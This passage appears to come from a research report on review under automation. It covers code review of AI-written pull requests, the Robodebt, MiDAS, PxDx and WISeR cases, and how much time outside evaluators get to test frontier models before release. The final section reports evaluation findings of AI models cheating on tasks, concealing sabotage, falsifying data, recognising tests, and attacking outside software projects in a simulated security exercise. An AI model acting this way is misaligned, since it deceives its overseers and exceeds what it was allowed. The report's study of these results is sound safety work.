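Selection could also raise approval rates. If maintainers learn to turn away poor submissions before reviewing them, those they review will be better on average. The median time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests growing backlogs. Reviewers with a backlog might comment less because they have less time, even if their trust hasn't changed.

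Agarwal and colleagues describe their trend as the opposite of habituation, but the two studies measured different things. Theirs measured whether anybody reviewed a pull request, while the other measured how individuals behaved when they reviewed one. Most of the rise in coverage also came after July 2025, when the data on individual reviewers end. Both trends could easily occur in the same project. Suppose a project receives 100 agent-written pull requests a month. At first people review 50 of them and write an average of 1.01 comments on each, or about 50 in all. Later they review 88 and write an average of 0.79 comments on each, or about 70 in all. Total human scrutiny rises even though each reviewed pull request gets less on average.

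### What reviewers report

Surveys can cover what the logs don't record, such as whether a reviewer felt rushed. For the survey of 2,590 developers mentioned earlier, Newman and colleagues first interviewed 24 developers at the same large software company, most of whom had very heavy review loads. They then emailed 28,130 people there who had recently commented on code, and ran the survey in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the question, 56 per cent said keeping up with the volume and pace of review had become harder, and 22 per cent said it had become easier.

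The table shows how often reviewers had particular experiences, and how many thought these had become more or less common since AI began writing code. Between 242 and 317 people answered each question about change.

| Experience | At least half the time | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
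| There was no evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| A change I wanted to review went in without me | 15% | 19% | 14% |

Descriptions lack context less often than before, perhaps because AI writes them, and authors ignore reviewers' comments less often too. Missed reviews have not clearly become more common. The main complaints were about size, speed and thoroughness. This fits the company records, in which most reviews still took place but fewer included a comment.

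Haste may be only one reason reviewers comment on less. In the survey, 71 per cent said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14 per cent disagreed. A reviewer who leaves style and simple bugs to software might write fewer comments and still do a better job. But 56 per cent also said review drained them more than before, and 53 per cent reported having less patience and focus for it.

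The survey's response rate was 9 per cent, or 6 per cent counting only people who finished. Overloaded reviewers may have been keener to complain, or too busy to reply, so the bias could go either way. Respondents also had to remember what review was like before AI. The choice of respondents matters too. Several interviewees complained of repeated mistakes and disrespectful authors, whereas survey respondents said both had become less common. Newman and colleagues had chosen most of the interviewees for their heavy loads, and a typical developer may notice little of a problem that falls mainly on a few reviewers.

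Some of the damage would not appear in a count of faults. In the survey, 62 per cent of respondents said that review now felt less like an opportunity for mentoring, and 19 per cent disagreed. One interviewee described acting as a go-between for the code author's AI. If a company loses this kind of teaching, some years later it may have fewer people who can review well, as the economic models predict.

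### How authors pass work to reviewers

An author normally explains a code change, tests it and agrees to maintain it. With AI, an author can submit a plausible change without doing any of this, leaving the work to the reviewer. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, call this unfinished work "reviewability debt". They surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 77.8 per cent reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. A quarter called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem.

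One respondent gave the example of a pull request that saves its author ten minutes but takes the reviewer an hour. The project loses 50 minutes, but the author still gains by submitting it. This is the externality from the economic models, with time in place of money. When the survey asked about differences in effort between authors and reviewers, 43 per cent of the usable answers described this kind of strain.

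The reviewers had found ways to return work to contributors. Two-thirds wanted an AI-written pull request to pass its automated tests before they would start, and 57 per cent wanted a clear description. Sixty-five per cent postponed or skipped changes with a vague description, and 51 per cent did the same with very large changes that the contributor had not broken down. Only 19 per cent applied the same entry criteria to everyone. Such rules protect reviewers' time, but they could also turn away newcomers who would have learned from feedback. To avoid this, over half of the respondents would ask a newcomer suspected of submitting AI output to show that they understood the change before a full review.

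Respondents were also less willing to accept AI-written code than human-written code without further explanation, even when it had passed its tests. For a change meant to tidy up code without altering what it does, 52 per cent would probably accept a human-written version and 20 per cent an AI-written one. The real gap may be smaller, because the AI question always came second and asked specifically about explanations from a human.

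These answers seem to contradict the rising approval rates on GitHub. People may overstate their own vigilance, or they may have become stricter after July 2025. Rahman and colleagues sought out people with relevant experience, partly through LinkedIn, so the percentages don't represent developers in general. The survey is more useful for showing how work moves between people than for measuring how often this happens.

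Baolin and Harvey report the same transfer of work at Google, based on 1,110 written comments that the company collected from engineers in the third quarter of 2025. The engineers said AI had sped up every kind of work they discussed, but for each kind they also complained about the effort of verifying its output. Time that an author saved on writing often became extra work for whoever checked the change.

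### Whether AI review relieves the reviewers

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78 per cent of the developers who answered thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68 per cent thought it had made them faster. Yet users of AI review tools found it no easier to keep up than non-users.

The tools may still be useful, since overload may lead people to use them. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. If AI cuts the time per review from 30 minutes to 20 while the number of reviews doubles, the reviewer still spends a third more time reviewing. The survey also had few respondents with no exposure to AI review to serve as a comparison, because 82 per cent had used AI for review and almost everyone else had seen its comments.

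The tools also create work. About 28 per cent of respondents said AI feedback was difficult or slow to verify at least half the time, and 54 per cent said it missed important issues that often. Nearly half regularly worried that their review was insufficient when they had relied on AI. At the company with the productivity target, automated review covered 84 per cent of pull requests, but changes that received detailed human review still took longer to merge than before the surge.

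AI review may help more if authors use it before they submit. When Newman and colleagues asked about changes to organisation and workflow, respondents most often chose expecting authors to review their own work first, by hand or with AI. Baolin and Harvey likewise recommend giving authors AI feedback while they write. The author then deals with false alarms and simple faults, so the person who benefits from the faster writing also does more of the checking. Support for this idea is mostly opinion so far, since neither source tested whether it reduces reviewers' workload or the number of faults that get through.

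None of these studies measured how many serious faults automated reviewers catch in daily use. One article in the collection by Agarwal and colleagues reports that the review tool CodeRabbit catches about 82 per cent of planted bugs. Another says that automated review finds style problems but misses faults that appear only under heavy load. Both could be right, because planted bugs may be much easier to find than the faults that experienced programmers overlook.

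### Figures from vendors

Companies that sell AI coding tools or software for measuring engineers' work publish statistics from their customers. Newman and colleagues cite a report by one of these companies, Faros AI, as one source for the claim that pull requests now outpace review. The usage data that these companies' products collect automatically can cover far more teams than any academic study and is probably reliable for simple counts.

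Vendor data is weaker evidence about causes and quality. A vendor chooses which results to publish, and one that sells a remedy for slow review gains from showing that review is slow. Outsiders usually can't check the data or see which customers the vendor left out. The customers also differ from other companies, and the mix changes over time. If fast-growing firms with more pull requests per reviewer sign up in the second year, the average can rise even though the number hasn't changed at any single firm.

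Academic studies of companies have some of the same problems. He and colleagues can't share the company's data either, but they published their methods, tested several explanations and reported the estimates that weakened their main result. Newman carried out the survey as an intern at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and the other three researchers work there. Their finding that AI review was not associated with an easier workload is more credible because it doesn't help Microsoft sell those tools. The survey's favourable ratings of AI review deserve more caution.

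### Productivity targets

A target for merged pull requests rewards engineers for writing code but not for checking a colleague's. As AI gets better, an engineer also gives up more pull requests for each hour spent on review. In a working month of 160 hours, an engineer who produces 21 pull requests gives up about 0.13 of one per hour of review, while one who produces 44 gives up about 0.28. An engineer who cares about the target therefore has twice as much reason to click "approve" and return to writing code.

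Some developers feel pressure to merge code quickly. One person interviewed by Newman and colleagues mentioned having to merge three pull requests a week, and others thought that performance reviews favoured such counts. Another complained that managers see how fast AI writes code but don't allow for the time it takes to review. One interviewee said that colleagues in a hurry "want an approval, they don't want a review".

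It is harder to show that targets made review less thorough. Everyone at the company that He and colleagues studied received the target on the same day, so there was no comparison group. Output barely changed then, but it rose as individual developers adopted AI, many of them in the months after the announcement. The target probably contributed by encouraging people to use the tools, which then produced more code than reviewers could examine in detail. Cheap, capable tools might have had much the same effect without a target. Reviewers on GitHub also wrote fewer comments, although many public projects have no manager who could set such a target.

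A better test would compare companies that have the same tools but reward different things, such as one that rewards only merged pull requests and one that also rewards reviews. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside output, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review. Coverage alone would be a poor target because reviewers can reach 100 per cent with silent approvals, and comment counts have a similar weakness because anyone can add a trivial comment. A high score for finding deliberately planted faults would be harder to fake, provided that reviewers don't know which changes contain them. Someone would need to remove those faults before the code goes into use.

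## Inquiries and court cases about automated decisions on people

A software team that skips a review can often repair the mistake with a later change, but when a government or an insurer skips one, somebody may receive a debt notice or a medical bill that they don't owe. Four cases are well documented. Australia used Robodebt to issue welfare debt notices, Michigan used MiDAS to accuse unemployed people of fraud, and the US insurer Cigna used PxDx to reject medical claims. The fourth, WISeR, is a pilot still running in Medicare, the US health programme for older people.

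| | Robodebt | MiDAS | PxDx | WISeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier check** | Compliance officers took part | Staff with a heavy caseload | A doctor's review, which many states require | Few claims reviewed before payment |
| **What changed** | Most cases ran online without staff | Software alone decided many fraud cases | Doctors signed off rejections in batches | AI can approve; a clinician must review refusals |
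| **Money at stake** | A$1.7 billion saving expected over five years | $260 million in earlier mistakes and missed fraud | Typically a few hundred dollars per claim | A share of averted spending goes to contractors |
| **Time per check** | None in most cases | None in automatic cases | 1.2 seconds on average | Unknown, but a reply is due within 72 hours |
| **Known errors** | Over A$750 million wrongly recovered | 93 per cent of automatic findings later reviewed | Unknown | Long delays; wrong refusals not yet counted |
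| **Duration** | Over four years | About two years | Over a decade by 2023 | Since January 2026 |

### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures cover a whole year. Robodebt spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights and treated any gap between this average and the person's own reports as a sign of overpayment. A person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose the job, and claim benefits with no income in the second half. Averaging gives an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so this person appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

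A compliance officer with the payslips could have spotted the mistake. Such officers had taken part in the earlier, annual reviews, but the new plan was to run most cases entirely online and go back about five years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, called the reduction in human involvement "critical to achieving the predicted savings", in a passage that Self-Employed Australia reproduced.

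The government wanted Robodebt to start as many cases in a week as the department usually started in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*. With the same staff, an hour-long check would have had to take about 70 seconds. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* reports that by late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week.

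*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, expressed reservations in 2014 that the robodebt proposal was going forward without testing. The inquiry also heard that officials ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal, according to AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations*. The department therefore lost the check on each case and also overrode the people who were supposed to check the plan.

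According to Services Australia, the agency that now runs welfare payments, the pilot began in early 2015 and the scheme continued under various names until late 2019. The Federal Court ruled it unlawful that year. The software applied fixed rules and was not AI in the usual sense. The main problem was the averaging rule, which better AI would not have fixed.

### MiDAS

Michigan had good reason to look for a better system for handling unemployment claims. Its unemployment office had failed to catch overpayments and fraud while swamped with claims during the Great Recession, Michigan Public reported in *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011). State auditors put the cost at $260 million. The MiDAS system followed in 2013 and judged whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. Its designers meant it to operate without human oversight,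 according to Bridge Michigan.

The state stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. Staff reviewed more than 20,000 of them in 2016, and Michigan Public (2016) reported that 93 per cent of the automatic fraud findings under review had been wrong.

Agency staff next reviewed about 28,000 cases in which the software had flagged possible fraud but staff had helped decide the outcome. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the results for the first 14,454. Staff upheld 7,582 and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 per cent. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had averaged quarterly wages, which can create false discrepancies much as Robodebt's averaging of yearly income did.

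So cases with some human involvement were wrong about half as often as those without any. Staff may have received different kinds of cases, so the comparison doesn't prove that they prevented errors. But involving a person was not nearly enough to prevent errors. An employee who sees only a person's average wage is unlikely to notice that the person earned nothing in the weeks in question.

People accused of fraud could have supplied the missing facts, but the state unemployment agency made that difficult. A state audit found that the agency needed to better explain why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). FOX 17 had found innocent people who faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

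Bridge Michigan reports that the system wrongly flagged 40,000 people with valid claims. The state settled a class action for $20 million in 2022, seven years after it stopped the automatic decisions. Split evenly among the 40,000, that would be $500 each, but the class may not have been the same group, and individual payments may have differed.

### PxDx

In many US states, an insurer's doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx system formally kept this step. Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023) describes how the software flagged claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnosis according to Cigna's list, and company doctors then signed off on the rejections in batches. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller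 and Armstrong, 2023) quotes a former Cigna doctor: "We literally click and submit."

Company documents obtained by the news organization ProPublica show that Cigna's doctors rejected over 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the same work would have taken about 25,000 hours, which is roughly 75 doctors working full time for the two months.

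The rejected bills were probably worth far more than the doctors' time. Former employees said that the listed tests and treatments typically cost a few hundred dollars each. At $300 each, 300,000 rejections come to $90 million. If a doctor's time cost $100 an hour, proper reviews would have cost $2.5 million. If doctors had found even 3 per cent of the rejections to be wrong, patients would have saved more than the reviews cost, but the insurer would have paid for both the reviews and the treatments. This is an extreme form of the externality in the economic models, because a wrong decision can leave the decision-maker better off.

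Cigna denies that it used the algorithm to reject claims without review, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *What we're reading more on Cigna's reviews of claims*. The Hospitalist reports that the company says it uses the technology to verify coding. A fast rejection isn't necessarily wrong. If a plan clearly excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, software can apply that rule correctly in a fraction of a second. But a doctor can't exercise medical judgement on a file that nobody has opened, which is presumably why the states require a doctor.

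Two members of Cigna plans, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. They allege that it broke a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. The published figures on PxDx don't include an error rate comparable to Michigan's 93 per cent.

Pay may have discouraged careful review at Cigna more widely. Debbie Day, a former medical director there, says a dashboard recorded how long doctors spent on claims and that their speed affected their raises and bonuses. Cigna says it didn't use the dashboard's scores to track individual doctors. If Day is right, the doctors had an incentive to review quickly, much like engineers who must meet a target for merged code.

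### WISeR

Until WISeR began, contractors examined only a small percentage of traditional Medicare claims before payment, and the government reimbursed their costs, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Since January 2026, WISeR has required doctors in six states to request advance approval for certain procedures, such as steroid injections for back pain, or have the claim reviewed before payment. Six technology companies carry out the reviews.

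CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, set out the rules in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025). Software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. CMS excluded emergency care and planned to exempt doctors whose requests pass at least 90 per cent of the time. On paper, the rules make sensible use of scarce reviewers by concentrating them on the decisions that could deprive a patient of treatment.

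CMS was less careful about the launch, which came six months after it announced the pilot. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for the records, found that the Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, had warned CMS about a month before launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS kept the launch date, and Innovaccer said it would approve every request until the software was ready, because "auto-affirming is the only path available". As a result, requests in Ohio went without the review that the pilot was supposed to introduce, at least for a while.

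Patients still had to wait for decisions. An Ohio practice complained in March of waiting more than a month and a half for the tracking number that goes with a decision. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, reports that the New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter in February, some for 23 days, although the limit for an initial decision was three days. In the records that EFF obtained, one request went unanswered for 83 days. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to get in about two weeks.

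CMS reacted much faster than the Australian government had. Within three months of the launch, it had written to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing letters or patterns of refusals. It threatened to withhold payment from Innovaccer. It also postponed two of the planned services in April, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter, the Arizona contractor, blamed technical problems and a short start-up period, and said its clinical reviews were not affected.

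Early results show that doctors performed fewer of the listed procedures. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent and the other listed services by 19.5 per cent, relative to the trend elsewhere. Neprash said they could not yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary".

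Some of the missing care may only have been delayed. If every patient began waiting four weeks longer, four of the 26 weeks' worth of procedures would move beyond the end of the study period, which alone would reduce the count by about 15 per cent. The delays were probably not that long everywhere. The second half of the year should show how much of the fall is lasting.

Congress has so far left the pilot running. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that a party-line Senate vote in July 2026 defeated an attempt to end it. GAO had concluded in May that CMS should have sent Congress the notice announcing WISeR before the notice took effect. The current spending law expires on 11 December, and a new one could still stop the pilot.

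### How WISeR's contractors earn money

A WISeR contractor earns nothing for approving a request. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* gives four steps for calculating the contractor's fee when a refusal stands.

1. CMS takes the average Medicare spending on that treatment in the region.
2. It deducts a discount for the share of claims that the old system would have refused anyway.
3. It multiplies the result by the contractor's payment rate.
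4. It adjusts the fee for the contractor's accuracy and speed.

In Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*, EFF says contractors can receive as much as 20 per cent of the savings. At that rate, the fee on a $2,000 treatment with a 3 per cent discount would be $2,000 × 0.97 × 0.20 = $388. EFF found that low scores for quality reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent, so the contractor would still receive at least $349.

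The main safeguard is that a contractor loses the fee if the doctor gets the refusal overturned. Suppose a successful challenge also costs the contractor $50 in staff time. Wrong refusals would then still be profitable on average unless doctors overturned about 89 per cent of them. That rate would be hard to reach, because a busy practice may choose another treatment or give up. The deterrent is somewhat stronger than this calculation implies, because a poor quality score reduces all of a contractor's fees and CMS can end the contractor's participation.

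Two contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. An incentive to refuse could explain this, but so could a large number of incomplete or unjustified requests. CMS could test these explanations by having independent clinicians review a random sample of refusals, and its audits of the contractors' decisions are meant to do something similar.

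### What Robodebt saved and what it cost

Robodebt has the clearest figures for comparing the expected savings with the later cost.

| | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Saving expected from the whole budget package over five years | 1,700 |
| Alleged debts, against about 526,000 people | 1,760 |
| Money wrongly recovered, from 381,000 people | Over 750 |
| Later settlement | 1,200 |

The figure for alleged debts comes from Shorten, the minister who dealt with the aftermath for the next government, and the last two figures come from AAP. The settlement included refunds and cancelled debts as well as compensation, so adding it to the A$750 million would count some of the money twice. If the government had paid the whole settlement in cash, it would have lost about A$450 million after subtracting what it had collected. The actual loss was smaller because cancelling an unpaid debt costs no cash. Even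 if the loss was close to zero, the government didn't get most of the A$1.7 billion it expected, before counting the cost of running the scheme, fighting the court cases and holding the inquiry.

The department could have afforded to keep people in the process. Checking 20,000 notices a week, at an hour each, would have taken about 530 full-time staff. At A$100,000 a year each, they would have cost A$265 million over five years, or 16 per cent of the expected saving. The time per check and the cost per person are rough assumptions, but even at three hours per check, the staff would have cost less than half of the expected saving.

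The results of the checks would have been the larger problem for the budget, because staff who asked for payslips would have found that many of the debts the forecast depended on collecting did not exist. Removing human review therefore made the plan look profitable mainly by hiding that it didn't work.

The 381,000 welfare recipients were the first to pay, losing an average of about A$2,000 each, and they had to wait, some of them for years, to get it back. The Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission* quotes the Commission as saying that people "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". Taxpayers later paid for the compensation. The ministers who approved the scheme could count the saving in the 2015 budget, but the repayments came out of later budgets.

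### What a human signature adds

People were involved at some stage in all four cases, but their ability to check the decisions varied widely. Cigna's doctors had about a second to review each claim, and Michigan's staff often had misleading wage data. In Texas, software and people seem to have disagreed often. AASM, a professional body for sleep medicine, cites a *Washington Post* analysis in which 62 per cent of WISeR requests there were approved initially and 84 per cent after human review. On those figures, further review reversed about 58 per cent of the initial refusals.

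If clinicians made those reversals after reading the files, they prevented many mistakes. But some reversals may have happened because a doctor sent in a missing document. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank that supports the pilot, says most later approvals in prior authorisation correct gaps in the paperwork. In such cases the first refusal may have been right on the evidence available, although the patient still had to wait.

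Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* expect clinicians with heavy workloads to defer to the AI. A very low reversal rate could mean that clinicians are deferring or that the software is excellent. To find out which, an organisation has to give some of the same cases to a second reviewer who doesn't know what the software recommended. Review time alone can still show that clinicians aren't reviewing cases properly, as it does when they spend 1.2 seconds on each.

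Appeals are a weak substitute for this kind of test. Paragon treats the 88 per cent of refusals that are never appealed as evidence that prior authorisation works, but former Cigna employees said that many patients would rather pay a few hundred dollars than appeal. Customers of US insurers appealed only about 0.2 per cent of more than 49 million denials in 2021, according to federal data cited by OPB. It seems unlikely that everyone who did not appeal agreed with the decision, and many may not have known why the insurer had refused.

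### The case for automating decisions

Automatic approval has the best support in these records. CMS cites a Massachusetts insurer's trial in which an AI tool immediately processed 88 per cent of requests for hip and knee procedures. If the software wrongly approves a request, the insurer pays for a procedure it could have refused, but the patient doesn't have to wait or fight a bill. An unnecessary operation can still hurt the patient, so the case for automatic approval is stronger for a scan than for spinal surgery.

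Human systems also make expensive mistakes. Michigan's office lost its $260 million before MiDAS existed. According to *Medicare Program Integrity*, by the health-policy research organisation KFF, 7.3 per cent of traditional Medicare payments in 2026, or $34 billion, broke the programme's rules. Many of these payments lacked only the right documents, so the figure greatly overstates fraud. But a government that reviews few claims in advance will pay for some treatment it shouldn't.

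Removing automated checks can be costly too. During the pandemic, Michigan's leaders removed the fraud controls from MiDAS, Bridge Michigan reports. Auditors later found the improper payments described in WDET's *Michigan Unemployment Agency Overpays $3.9 Billion in Improper Benefits, Audit Says*. They blamed several decisions by the agency's leaders, so the missing controls can't explain the whole sum.

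Some of the evidence for WISeR supports reviewing claims in general more than it supports using AI. Medicare began requiring prior authorisation for five types of outpatient treatment, including eyelid surgery and botulinum injections. According to CMS, it spent $51 million on them in the last six months of 2019 but only $35 million in the same months of 2023. A similar rule for regular ambulance journeys did not increase emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. Both schemes predate WISeR and its payment by results. They show that a government can add checks without obvious harm, at least for carefully chosen services.

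Automated decisions are also easier to correct in bulk. Because 72 per cent of Michigan's reversals shared one cause, the agency could look for other cases with the same kind of wage data. Mistakes by many different clerks would have been harder to find. But the same uniformity let one bad rule harm thousands of people before anyone stopped it. The agency began its large review of old cases only after the automatic decisions had ended. A check of 100 random cases in the first month would almost certainly have revealed an error rate of 93 per cent.

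### Which systems get an inquiry

Royal commissions rarely examine software that works, so these cases show how organisations lose human review but not how often this leads to disaster. Suppose ten automated systems fail badly, and all ten had dropped human checks. The failure rate is 20 per cent if 50 systems in the country had dropped them, but 1 per cent if 1,000 had. An inquiry into only the ten failures can't establish which rate is correct.

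Hindsight makes the causes look clearer than they were. Collins's warning about testing stands out because Robodebt failed. Officials may have raised similar doubts about many other proposals that worked well, and no inquiry would have published their memos. An objection doesn't prove that a plan will fail, but it's reasonable to expect an answer to it before launch.

This problem affects WISeR less because CMS planned from the start to evaluate it, whatever the results. Still, its early records became public through a critic's lawsuit, and the doctors who sent in complaints may have had worse experiences than those who didn't. By contrast, auditors examined the traffic cameras in Victoria and Queensland without being prompted by a scandal, and found that people checked every case that led to a fine.

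Inquiries also arrive late. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission published *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), its investigation into six people referred by the Royal Commission, eleven years after the Robodebt pilot began. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission had recommended that government publish the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and called for a body to review such systems. If that body chose systems at random instead of waiting for complaints, its reports could show how many organisations remove human checks without causing serious harm.

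## How much time outside testers get before a frontier model is released

Frontier models are the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Their developers often invite outsiders, including private organisations and government institutes, to look for problems before release, whereas inquiries usually begin after an automated system has harmed people. What these third-party evaluators can find depends partly on how long they have to test the model.

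A test window can be measured in three ways. Calendar access runs from the day the evaluator receives the model until its release. Working time is the part of that period the evaluator spends testing. The time left to act runs from the delivery of results to the release, and is when the developer can fix any fault, ask for another test or postpone the launch. Suppose an evaluator receives a model on 1 March, tests it from 5 to 12 March and reports on 13 March, and the developer releases it on 15 March. The evaluator has two weeks of access and eight days of working time, and the developer has two days to act on the results.

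### Test windows since 2023

Developers publish some of these dates in system cards, their reports on a model's tests and safeguards, and evaluators publish others. Most of the dates in the table come from Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (June 2026), which covers models up to GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models on the list, did the research and Chen spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. The dates for the last two models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.

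| Model | Release | Outside tester | Calendar access | Working time | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | Up to 7 months | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside groups | Unknown | "A number of weeks" | Unknown |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Outside experts | About 10 weeks | Unknown | Testing went on after release |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days | 3 days |
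| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Unknown | About a week | Unknown |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 7 days at most | Unknown |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | METR | Unknown | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Unknown |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 28 days | Three weeks | 6 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | Less than a week | Unknown |
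| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | METR | 15 days | 10 days to a first draft | 5 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 11 days | 8 days | 3 or 4 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | Unknown | 3 working days | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days | Unknown | No formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 21 days | 8 days | 14 days |
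| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | UK AISI | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research | Unknown | 3 days | Unknown |

Testers probably had less time than the earliest entries suggest. OpenAI began recruiting experts for GPT-4 seven months before release, but someone who joined in the last month had much less time. GPT-4o's testers received different versions at different stages, and their work continued for about six weeks after launch. Google's outside groups tested a February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which launched that month, so some of the testing may have happened after launch.

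### Three weeks with GPT-5

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5, a version saved during development, on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before release. A European code of practice considers that the minimum appropriate time for most such tests. METR worked for three weeks and sent OpenAI an interim report on 1 August, as Lucas Sato of METR has confirmed.

METR assessed whether GPT-5, or a somewhat better successor, could speed up AI research more than tenfold or keep itself running without human help. It concluded that both were very unlikely unless progress suddenly accelerated. Its main measurement was the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

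The evaluation also checked whether this figure was reliable. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI monitor read GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, but the evidence suggested that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model. A team with only a few days could probably have run the same tasks, but it would have had less reason to trust the scores.

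### Three working days with Claude Opus 4.6

UK AISI had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it on Thursday 5 February 2026. Its American counterpart, CAISI, had one week. Apollo Research, which specialises in deception and sabotage by AI systems, received a first checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and a second the following Monday. Eight of the 12 days between the first checkpoint and the release were full working days, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that.

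Apollo expected to need a significant amount of time to develop its experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. The system card therefore didn't include Apollo's conclusions on the subjects it studies. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had become better at concealing sabotage, though not by enough to affect the decision to release it. Outside experiments might have confirmed or challenged that judgement.

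Apollo was probably right to decline rather than publish a few reassuring results. A reader can easily take "the evaluator found no sabotage" as evidence of safety, even if the evaluator had little chance of finding any. But Apollo's decision had no visible effect on the launch, which went ahead without an assessment.

### Three days with GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's most capable model when it was released on 3 September 2026, and the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Apollo had three days to test a nearly final version, including two with high-throughput access, which let it run many tests at once.

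Apollo used the time to run tens of thousands of trials. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained the harm false data would cause.

Astra often recognised that it was in a test, which makes the improvement less reassuring. Its reasoning included statements to this effect in 41 per cent of samples at one setting and 51 per cent at a higher one. Because of this and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Fast access let Apollo collect a large sample, but it would have needed more time to design tests that Astra was less likely to recognise.

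UK AISI also tested Astra for a limited period, but OpenAI does not say how long. It built a new test, based on recent incidents, in which the model tries to solve a hard security exercise and could attack outside software projects to do so. Astra took such actions in 60 of 499 simulations when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. The institute did not know whether Astra would behave this way outside a simulation and was still investigating when OpenAI published the card. It also had not finished testing how well people could monitor Astra while it worked as an agent.

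### Why UK AISI did not test Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners two days before Astra came out. The Financial Times reported that the company had not given it to UK AISI beforehand, the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute. Anthropic has not publicly explained why.

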